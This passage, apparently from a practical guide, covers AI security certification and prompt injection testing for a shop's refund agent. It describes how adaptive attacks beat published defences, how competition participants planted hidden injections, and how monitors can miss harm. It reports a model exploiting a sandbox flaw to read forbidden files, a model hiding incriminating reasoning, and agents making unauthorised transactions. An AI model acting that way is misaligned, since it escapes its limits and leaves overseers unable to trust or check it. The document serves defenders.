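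AIUC's founders answer that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since losses on certified agents would fall directly on AIUC. The strength of that reason depends on who pays the claims. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports that AIUC earns a commission on a partner insurer's policies. If so, the insurer would pay a claim of 1 million dollars, while AIUC would lose future commission and some of its reputation. Mindgard itself sells AI security testing, so a buyer who cares about this argument should ask AIUC what share of the losses it bears.

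AIUC disclosed its commercial interest to the Financial Stability Board and warned that relying on a few certifiers could create "correlated false confidence". It also said that a supplier's certificate doesn't prove that a customer has configured the product safely. This is the limitation that matters most in practice for the garden centre chain, because a certificate for the shop's assistant would not cover the chain's version, which has a higher refund limit and different documents.

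More suppliers and auditors are accepting AIUC-1. By 27 August 2026, the coding tool maker Cursor listed it on its security page beside SOC 2 and the two ISO certificates, according to ConductAtlas (2026). Nobody has yet published evidence that certified agents have fewer incidents than similar uncertified ones, and such evidence would be more useful than a longer list of adopters.

Zeltser also advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results and to look closely at the safety and society domains, where documents alone can satisfy some requirements. For example, the core evidence for both society requirements is test results from the developer of the underlying model, so the shop could meet them without testing anything itself.

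### The EU AI Act and its cybersecurity standard

The security requirements in Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act apply only to high-risk AI systems, which include systems for selecting job applicants or judging whether someone can repay a loan. These systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must withstand attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour. A shop's assistant that handles refunds for kettles is probably not high-risk, but it probably would be if the shop adapted it to screen job applications.

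Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be resilient but doesn't prescribe a penetration test, so it only implies security testing. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems before putting them on the market, as part of general risk management. Most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems may assess their own compliance, so the Act doesn't generally oblige them to hire outside testers.

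These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the regulation took effect on 27 July. According to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products.

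Article 55 of the Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) also analyses this article. The testing duty may apply to the company that supplies the shop's model, but it doesn't extend to the shop's refund tool or document search.

The draft standard prEN 18282 is meant to help providers meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15. StandICT.eu's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* lists poisoning, deceptive inputs and attacks on confidentiality among the standard's subjects. DIN, the German standards institute, published the draft on 15 May 2026 and took comments until 15 July (*Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, 2026). The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the final vote on such standards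 if the public enquiry goes well. That would speed up publication, but they would leave the comments for the next version.

According to DIN, the draft covers AI-specific cybersecurity but not conventional cybersecurity. A test based only on this standard could therefore miss ordinary web flaws such as SQL injection. The standard will be voluntary, but providers who follow it will find it easier to show that they comply with the Act.

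### The ETSI standard that grew from the UK code

The UK government's voluntary code of practice for the cybersecurity of AI became the basis for a European standard, EN 304 223, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. ETSI, a European standards organisation, adopted the standard on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it too. Companies must follow it only if a contract or another rule requires it.

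ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) requires developers to test every model, application and system for security before releasing it. System operators, the organisations that put an AI system into use, must also test it before deployment, with the developers' support. The standard recommends that both use independent testers with relevant skills.

If the garden centre chain follows the standard, it has to test the assistant itself as well as get the shop's report. The shop has to test because it is the developer, and the chain because it becomes a system operator when it connects the assistant to its own orders. The shop should share its findings so that the chain can concentrate on what differs, such as the higher refund limit.

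ETSI names indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart from other software, and accepts that some risk will remain whatever controls a company adds. It requires developers to tell system operators about threats they can't resolve, and operators to pass this on to users. The shop would have to tell the chain that a stranger's text may still influence the assistant's replies, which would be hard to reconcile with a promise of complete protection.

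Developers should also treat a major update as a new version and test it again. The standard does not specify a fixed interval for retests or a number of attempts. A companion document, TS 104 216, explains how to assess whether a system conforms.

### NIST's unfinished overlays

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that federal agencies must use and many companies adopt voluntarily. The catalogue includes penetration testing, and NIST's baseline for the most sensitive federal systems calls for independent testers. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system.

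NIST published a concept paper on SP 800-53 control overlays for AI on 14 August 2025. The paper proposed five overlays, including one for assistants based on LLMs, one for single agents and one for groups of agents. In January 2026, NIST released a discussion draft for predictive AI, which makes forecasts or classifications. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, listed no finished overlay as of its last update on 20 October 2026.

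NIST made that update to rename the project, previously called COSAiS, after an executive order directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The overlays for LLM assistants and agents don't yet require or recommend any particular test. If a supplier claims to comply with them, the chain should ask which document the supplier means.

### What each instrument gives a buyer

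| Instrument | Who must follow it | What evidence it yields | How often it is renewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Companies whose customers require it | An auditor's opinion on the company's controls | Usually every year |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Companies whose customers require it | A certificate for the management of information security | Every three years, with annual checks |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Companies whose customers require it | A certificate for the management of AI | Every three years, with annual checks |
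| AIUC-1 | Companies whose customers require it | A certificate, an audit report and results of attacks on a named agent | Audit every year, tests at least every quarter |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Technical documents and the provider's declaration of conformity | After a substantial change to the system |
| prEN 18282 | Nobody, though providers of high-risk systems may choose to | Support for a claim to meet Article 15, once the standard is final | No fixed interval |
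| EN 304 223 | Companies bound to it by contract or another rule | Records of security tests by the developer and the operator | New tests advised after major updates |
| NIST's AI overlays | Nobody yet | None yet | Not yet set |

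## Does passing the tests mean the application is safe?

Even if none of the 8,000 prompt injection attempts in the kitchen shop's tests succeeds and the shop holds every certificate its buyers ask for, attackers can still send tickets unlike any the testers tried. Companies rarely publish how often attacks on their live applications succeed, so the best evidence on how well tests predict that success comes from experiments and public competitions.

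### Twelve defences that had passed their tests

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but attackers who adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

Many of the original tests used fixed attacks, which stay the same however the defence responds. An adaptive attacker changes the attack after seeing the result and tries again. Nasr and colleagues tested adaptive attacks using computer programs and more than 500 people in an online competition. They also checked the successful attacks by hand, in case an attack had only fooled the judge.

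| Kind of defence | Number tested | What it does | Success rate of adaptive programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 3 | Adds instructions or marks which text to trust | Above 95% |
| Training | 3 | Retrains the model on examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering | 4 | Checks text with a separate classifier | 71% for one, above 90% for three |
| Hidden checks | 2 | Runs a secret test for signs that the text has redirected the model | 76% to 95% for one, every case for the other |

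Two of the prompting defences let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks. Attacks on one of the retrained models succeeded 2% of the time on the same benchmark, but adaptive attacks raised that to 96%.

A customer wouldn't necessarily get past such a filter nine times out of ten, because the programs had large computing budgets and those attacking the filters could see the suspicion score for each attempt. But people with much less feedback also got through. The programs succeeded in 69% of a selected set of cases, while in each of those cases at least one human participant succeeded.

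A low attack success rate on a fixed test set is therefore poor evidence of safety against attackers who adapt. The results apply less to limits enforced by ordinary code, because all 12 defences depend on how a model reacts to hostile text.

### What public competitions have measured

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs competitions in which members of the public attack AI agents for prize money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an early one, held with the UK AI Security Institute. Participants made more than 2 million attempts in a month and caused about 60,000 policy violations, according to *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the results. Attacks succeeded against every agent, and Gray Swan reported success rates from about 1.5% to 6.5%, depending on the model.

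A later competition, in the last quarter of 2025, tested only indirect prompt injection. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its final reply showed no sign of it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted.

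The overall rate was 3.2% of attempts. However, participants could try an attack privately before submitting it for judging, and they submitted only 67,634 attacks. The rate was 12.8% of submissions.

Dziemian and colleagues regard their success rates as an upper bound for attacks within a single turn, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers usually know less, but they may be more skilled than the average participant, and they can keep using a good attack once they find one. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of ideas. Most of the models ran without their reasoning mode, and turning it on could have raised or lowered the rates.

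Old attacks can make a new model look safer than it is. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition on every model. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, but none of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded on Opus 4.5. If the shop's testers used only attacks that had worked on weak models, they might see none succeed on a strong one and learn little about what a skilled attacker could do.

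Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. It also describes a three-week bug bounty on agents set up as companies deploy them, which should come closer to testing a whole application.

### Results for current models

AI companies publish safety test results in documents called system cards. Anthropic and OpenAI both report how often an indirect prompt injection succeeds at least once in 15 attempts, averaged across scenarios. The July figures below are from Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5, as reported in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The September figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and are based on 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's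 competitions in early 2026.

| Model | Anthropic's results, July 2026 | OpenAI's results, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | – |

A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol had been equally vulnerable in every scenario, at least one of 15 independent attempts would have succeeded in 38% of cases. The measured rate was 20%, which suggests that the successes were concentrated in certain scenarios. A company using Sol would need to know whether its application resembles those scenarios, which the average success rate doesn't show.

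OpenAI also runs its own tests with GPT-Red, a model that it trained to attack other models. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of the indirect attacks, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so successful attacks fell from 38 per 1,000 to about two. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports about 29 per 1,000 for GPT-6 Sol in October. A company that chose another GPT-6 model based on Astra's score could therefore end up with a much more vulnerable one.

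In Dziemian and colleagues' rerun, the same attacks worked 45% of the time on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on the later Gemini 3 Pro. The security company PromptArmor says its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, is the only known one with any successful attacks on the newer Gemini 4 Carbon. That could mean Carbon is unusually hard to attack, or that few benchmarks have used strong enough attacks. PromptArmor also has a commercial reason to advertise a benchmark that succeeds where others fail.

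### Why the companies' figures don't match

GPT-5.6 Sol scores 20.0% in one company's results and 27.0% in the other's, a larger gap than the one between many rival models. The companies may have used different attacks or settings, and OpenAI warns that its figures for older models may be for later versions of those models.

Safeguards can greatly change test results. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. A company that builds its own browser agent may not get the same protections.

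Test results also depend on the type of task. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, according to VentureBeat. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1%.

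Test results also depend on how strong the attacks are. Participants in the late-2025 competition beat Opus 4.5 in 0.5% of all attempts, including those by beginners and failed experiments. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a separate Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks, the success rate was 4.7% for a single attempt and 63% within 100 attempts.

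Even the ranking of models can reverse from one set of tests to another. In Anthropic's comparison, Sol was the most robust of the three GPT-5.6 models and Luna the least. OpenAI's own tests produced the opposite order, with indirect attacks succeeding 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports that at Cisco, tests with one message also ranked models differently from tests with several.

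System cards can still help the shop decide which models to try. To choose between those models, the shop should run the same attacks on each one inside its own application, with the same tools and filters.

### Have success rates fallen?

Newer models have mostly done better on repeated tests. Anthropic's rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, and OpenAI's fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-5.6 Sol, at 20.0%, was barely better than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, at 20.8%.

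Some of the improvement may be specific to the tests. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red and measures them with it. Gray Swan gives participating companies the successful attacks on their own models, which they can use in training. Training on these attacks is a sensible way to make models safer, but it makes later results on similar attacks weaker evidence of how the models handle unfamiliar ones. The threefold drop in OpenAI's rate on Gray Swan's attacks is better evidence than its internal score, because an outside company collected those attacks.

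Companies also replace tests that have become too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) states that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, meaning they scored too high for the tests to distinguish between them. OpenAI has since dropped two older prompt injection tests from its system cards for this reason. Replacing tests keeps the results informative but makes progress over several years harder to track.

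A lower success rate per attempt doesn't necessarily mean fewer successful attacks. Judging by OpenAI's internal rates, attackers who sent GPT-6 Astra 18 times as many messages as they sent GPT-5.6 Sol would succeed about as many times.

### What changes after release

The shop tests its assistant on a particular day, but the assistant and the attacks keep changing. OpenAI published its GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September 2026 and added results for GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covered an update to those two models on 7 October, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. A company that always used the newest version and tested once a quarter could have run several models it had never tested.

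A new tool can be risky even if it works perfectly. Suppose the shop lets the assistant email receipts. If the tool accepts any address, an attacker who plants an instruction in a delivery note has another way to send data out. The old tests would still pass because none of them involves email.

New documents can cause the same kind of problem. If the shop adds customer reviews to document search, strangers get a new way to feed text to the model. Attackers also learn from each other. Dziemian and colleagues found that one group of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models, so one published attack can affect many applications even if their developers have changed nothing.

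| Change | What may no longer hold | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Model or model version | Resistance to attacks, and correct answers to genuine requests | Full attack set, harmless tickets, policy questions |
| System prompt or guardrail | The balance between blocked attacks and blocked customers | Full attack set and harmless tickets |
| Tool or permission | The limit on what a successful attack can do | The tool without the model, then attacks that combine it with existing tools |
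| Document source | Who can put text into the context window, and who can read it | Retriever permissions, then attacks planted through the new source |
| Display feature | Safe handling of replies | Marker text, including combinations with existing features |
| Supplier or package | The approved inventory and data routes | Hashes, isolation and provider routing |
| Published attack or an incident | The assumption that the old attack set was broad enough | A version adapted to the shop, then the controls that should contain it |

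The shop needs a rule for deciding when to retest, because developers under pressure tend to call their own changes minor. Correcting a spelling mistake in a help article doesn't justify rerunning all 8,000 attempts. One workable rule is to retest whenever a change affects what the model reads, what it can do or where its output goes. Any change to the model itself also requires a retest. Scheduled retests with new attacks cover cases where attackers change their methods but the application stays the same.

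### What monitoring adds

Tests before release cover the attacks that testers thought to try. Monitoring can show what attackers are actually doing, provided it covers the agent's actions. The most successful attacks in Gray Swan's competition left no sign in the agent's reply, so an employee who reads only replies could miss them. The shop has to compare tool calls and payments with its own rules.

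Suppose the shop usually receives 400 refund requests a day, or about three every ten minutes. It could pause automatic refunds after 20 payments in ten minutes and alert an employee. If each refund is 50 dollars, a sudden attack would cost at most 1,000 dollars before the pause. An attacker who got one refund an hour would stay below that threshold and could take 1,200 dollars a day, so the shop would also need a check that covers a longer period, such as a daily review of refunds that don't match the policy.

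Poireault reports that OWASP contributor Ariel Fogel recommends monitoring that works as fast as the agents do and can contain an attack automatically, since an attack may unfold in minutes. Fogel also recommends short-lived credentials and records that link each action to an agent. These measures limit how long a successful attacker can keep going and make it easier to work out what happened.

Monitoring can also miss problems. OpenAI uses significant computing power to monitor all tool use by GPT-6 Astra in its products, but found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. A monitor that relies on the model to reveal a problem may therefore become less useful as models change. A payment record doesn't have this weakness. The shop should test its monitoring before release by triggering the alert with harmless payments.

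### Should the money go into testing or into limiting damage?

One view is that tests against known attacks give false comfort, so companies should spend their money on limiting what a successful attacker can do. Fogel argues for going beyond prevention, and Dziemian and colleagues call for designs that restrict agents and stop untrusted text from controlling what they do. The retest of the 12 defences strongly supports the claim about false comfort, because developers who trusted an attack success rate of 1% or 2% had badly underestimated what a determined attacker could achieve.

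Simple arithmetic also supports setting limits. Suppose attackers send the shop 1,000 hostile tickets about real orders, and each successful ticket gets the largest refund the code allows.

| Refund limit in code | Loss if 0.2% of attacks succeed | Loss if 90% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 dollars | 10,000 dollars | 4.5 million dollars |
| 50 dollars | 100 dollars | 45,000 dollars |

Lowering the limit cuts the loss by 99% in both columns. A more robust model may keep the shop's losses at the level in the first column for a while, but an attacker who adapts could push them towards the second. The shop can't know in advance how far, but it does know the refund limit, provided that the code enforces it.

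That condition is the best argument for the opposing view, which holds that tests find ordinary mistakes cheaply, catch faults that return and show whether the limits work. Limits are software and settings, and they fail too, as the Lockdown Mode flaw shows. Anthropic reported that during outside testing, its model Mythos 5.1 exploited a sandbox weakness to read files it should not have been able to reach. Fogel described attacks that a list of approved commands made easier, because the list already contained everything the attacker needed. A company that spent its whole budget on limits and never tested them wouldn't know about such gaps.

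Tests can also show that a measure works for one kind of harm but not for another. OpenAI gave its agents a policy on when to ask the user for approval, then tested them on deliberately confusing workplace tasks. The policy reduced the rate of unauthorised transactions by GPT-5.6 Sol from 38.0% to 7.4%. It made no clear difference to data leaks by GPT-6 Astra (4.3% before and 4.5% after), which someone could not have predicted from reading the policy.

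The claim about ordinary mistakes is well supported too. OWASP AI Exchange notes that many failures in document search come from configuration errors, such as access permissions that don't carry over from the original system, and that testers who only send prompts will miss them. Cobalt's LLM tests also found many ordinary web flaws. The shop can check its refund limit with two requests and its retriever with two test customers, without guessing what an attacker will write.

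Rerunning old tests has the more limited benefit of catching faults that return. OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on new models, but like any fixed set, these can detect only old weaknesses. A test that every recent model passes cannot rank those models, but the shop should keep it if it is cheap to run, because a future model might fail it.

Under either view, a low attack success rate shouldn't be advertised as proof of safety, and the limits still need direct tests. The views differ mainly over long prompt injection runs like the shop's 8,000 attempts. Once code caps each improper refund at 50 dollars, another week spent looking for new ways to obtain one may cost more than it saves. Leaking another customer's address is different, because the shop can't cap the harm or take the address back. If the model must have such data while it reads strangers' text, skilled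 testers who adapt their attacks are worth paying for, even though they can't show that the next attacker will fail.
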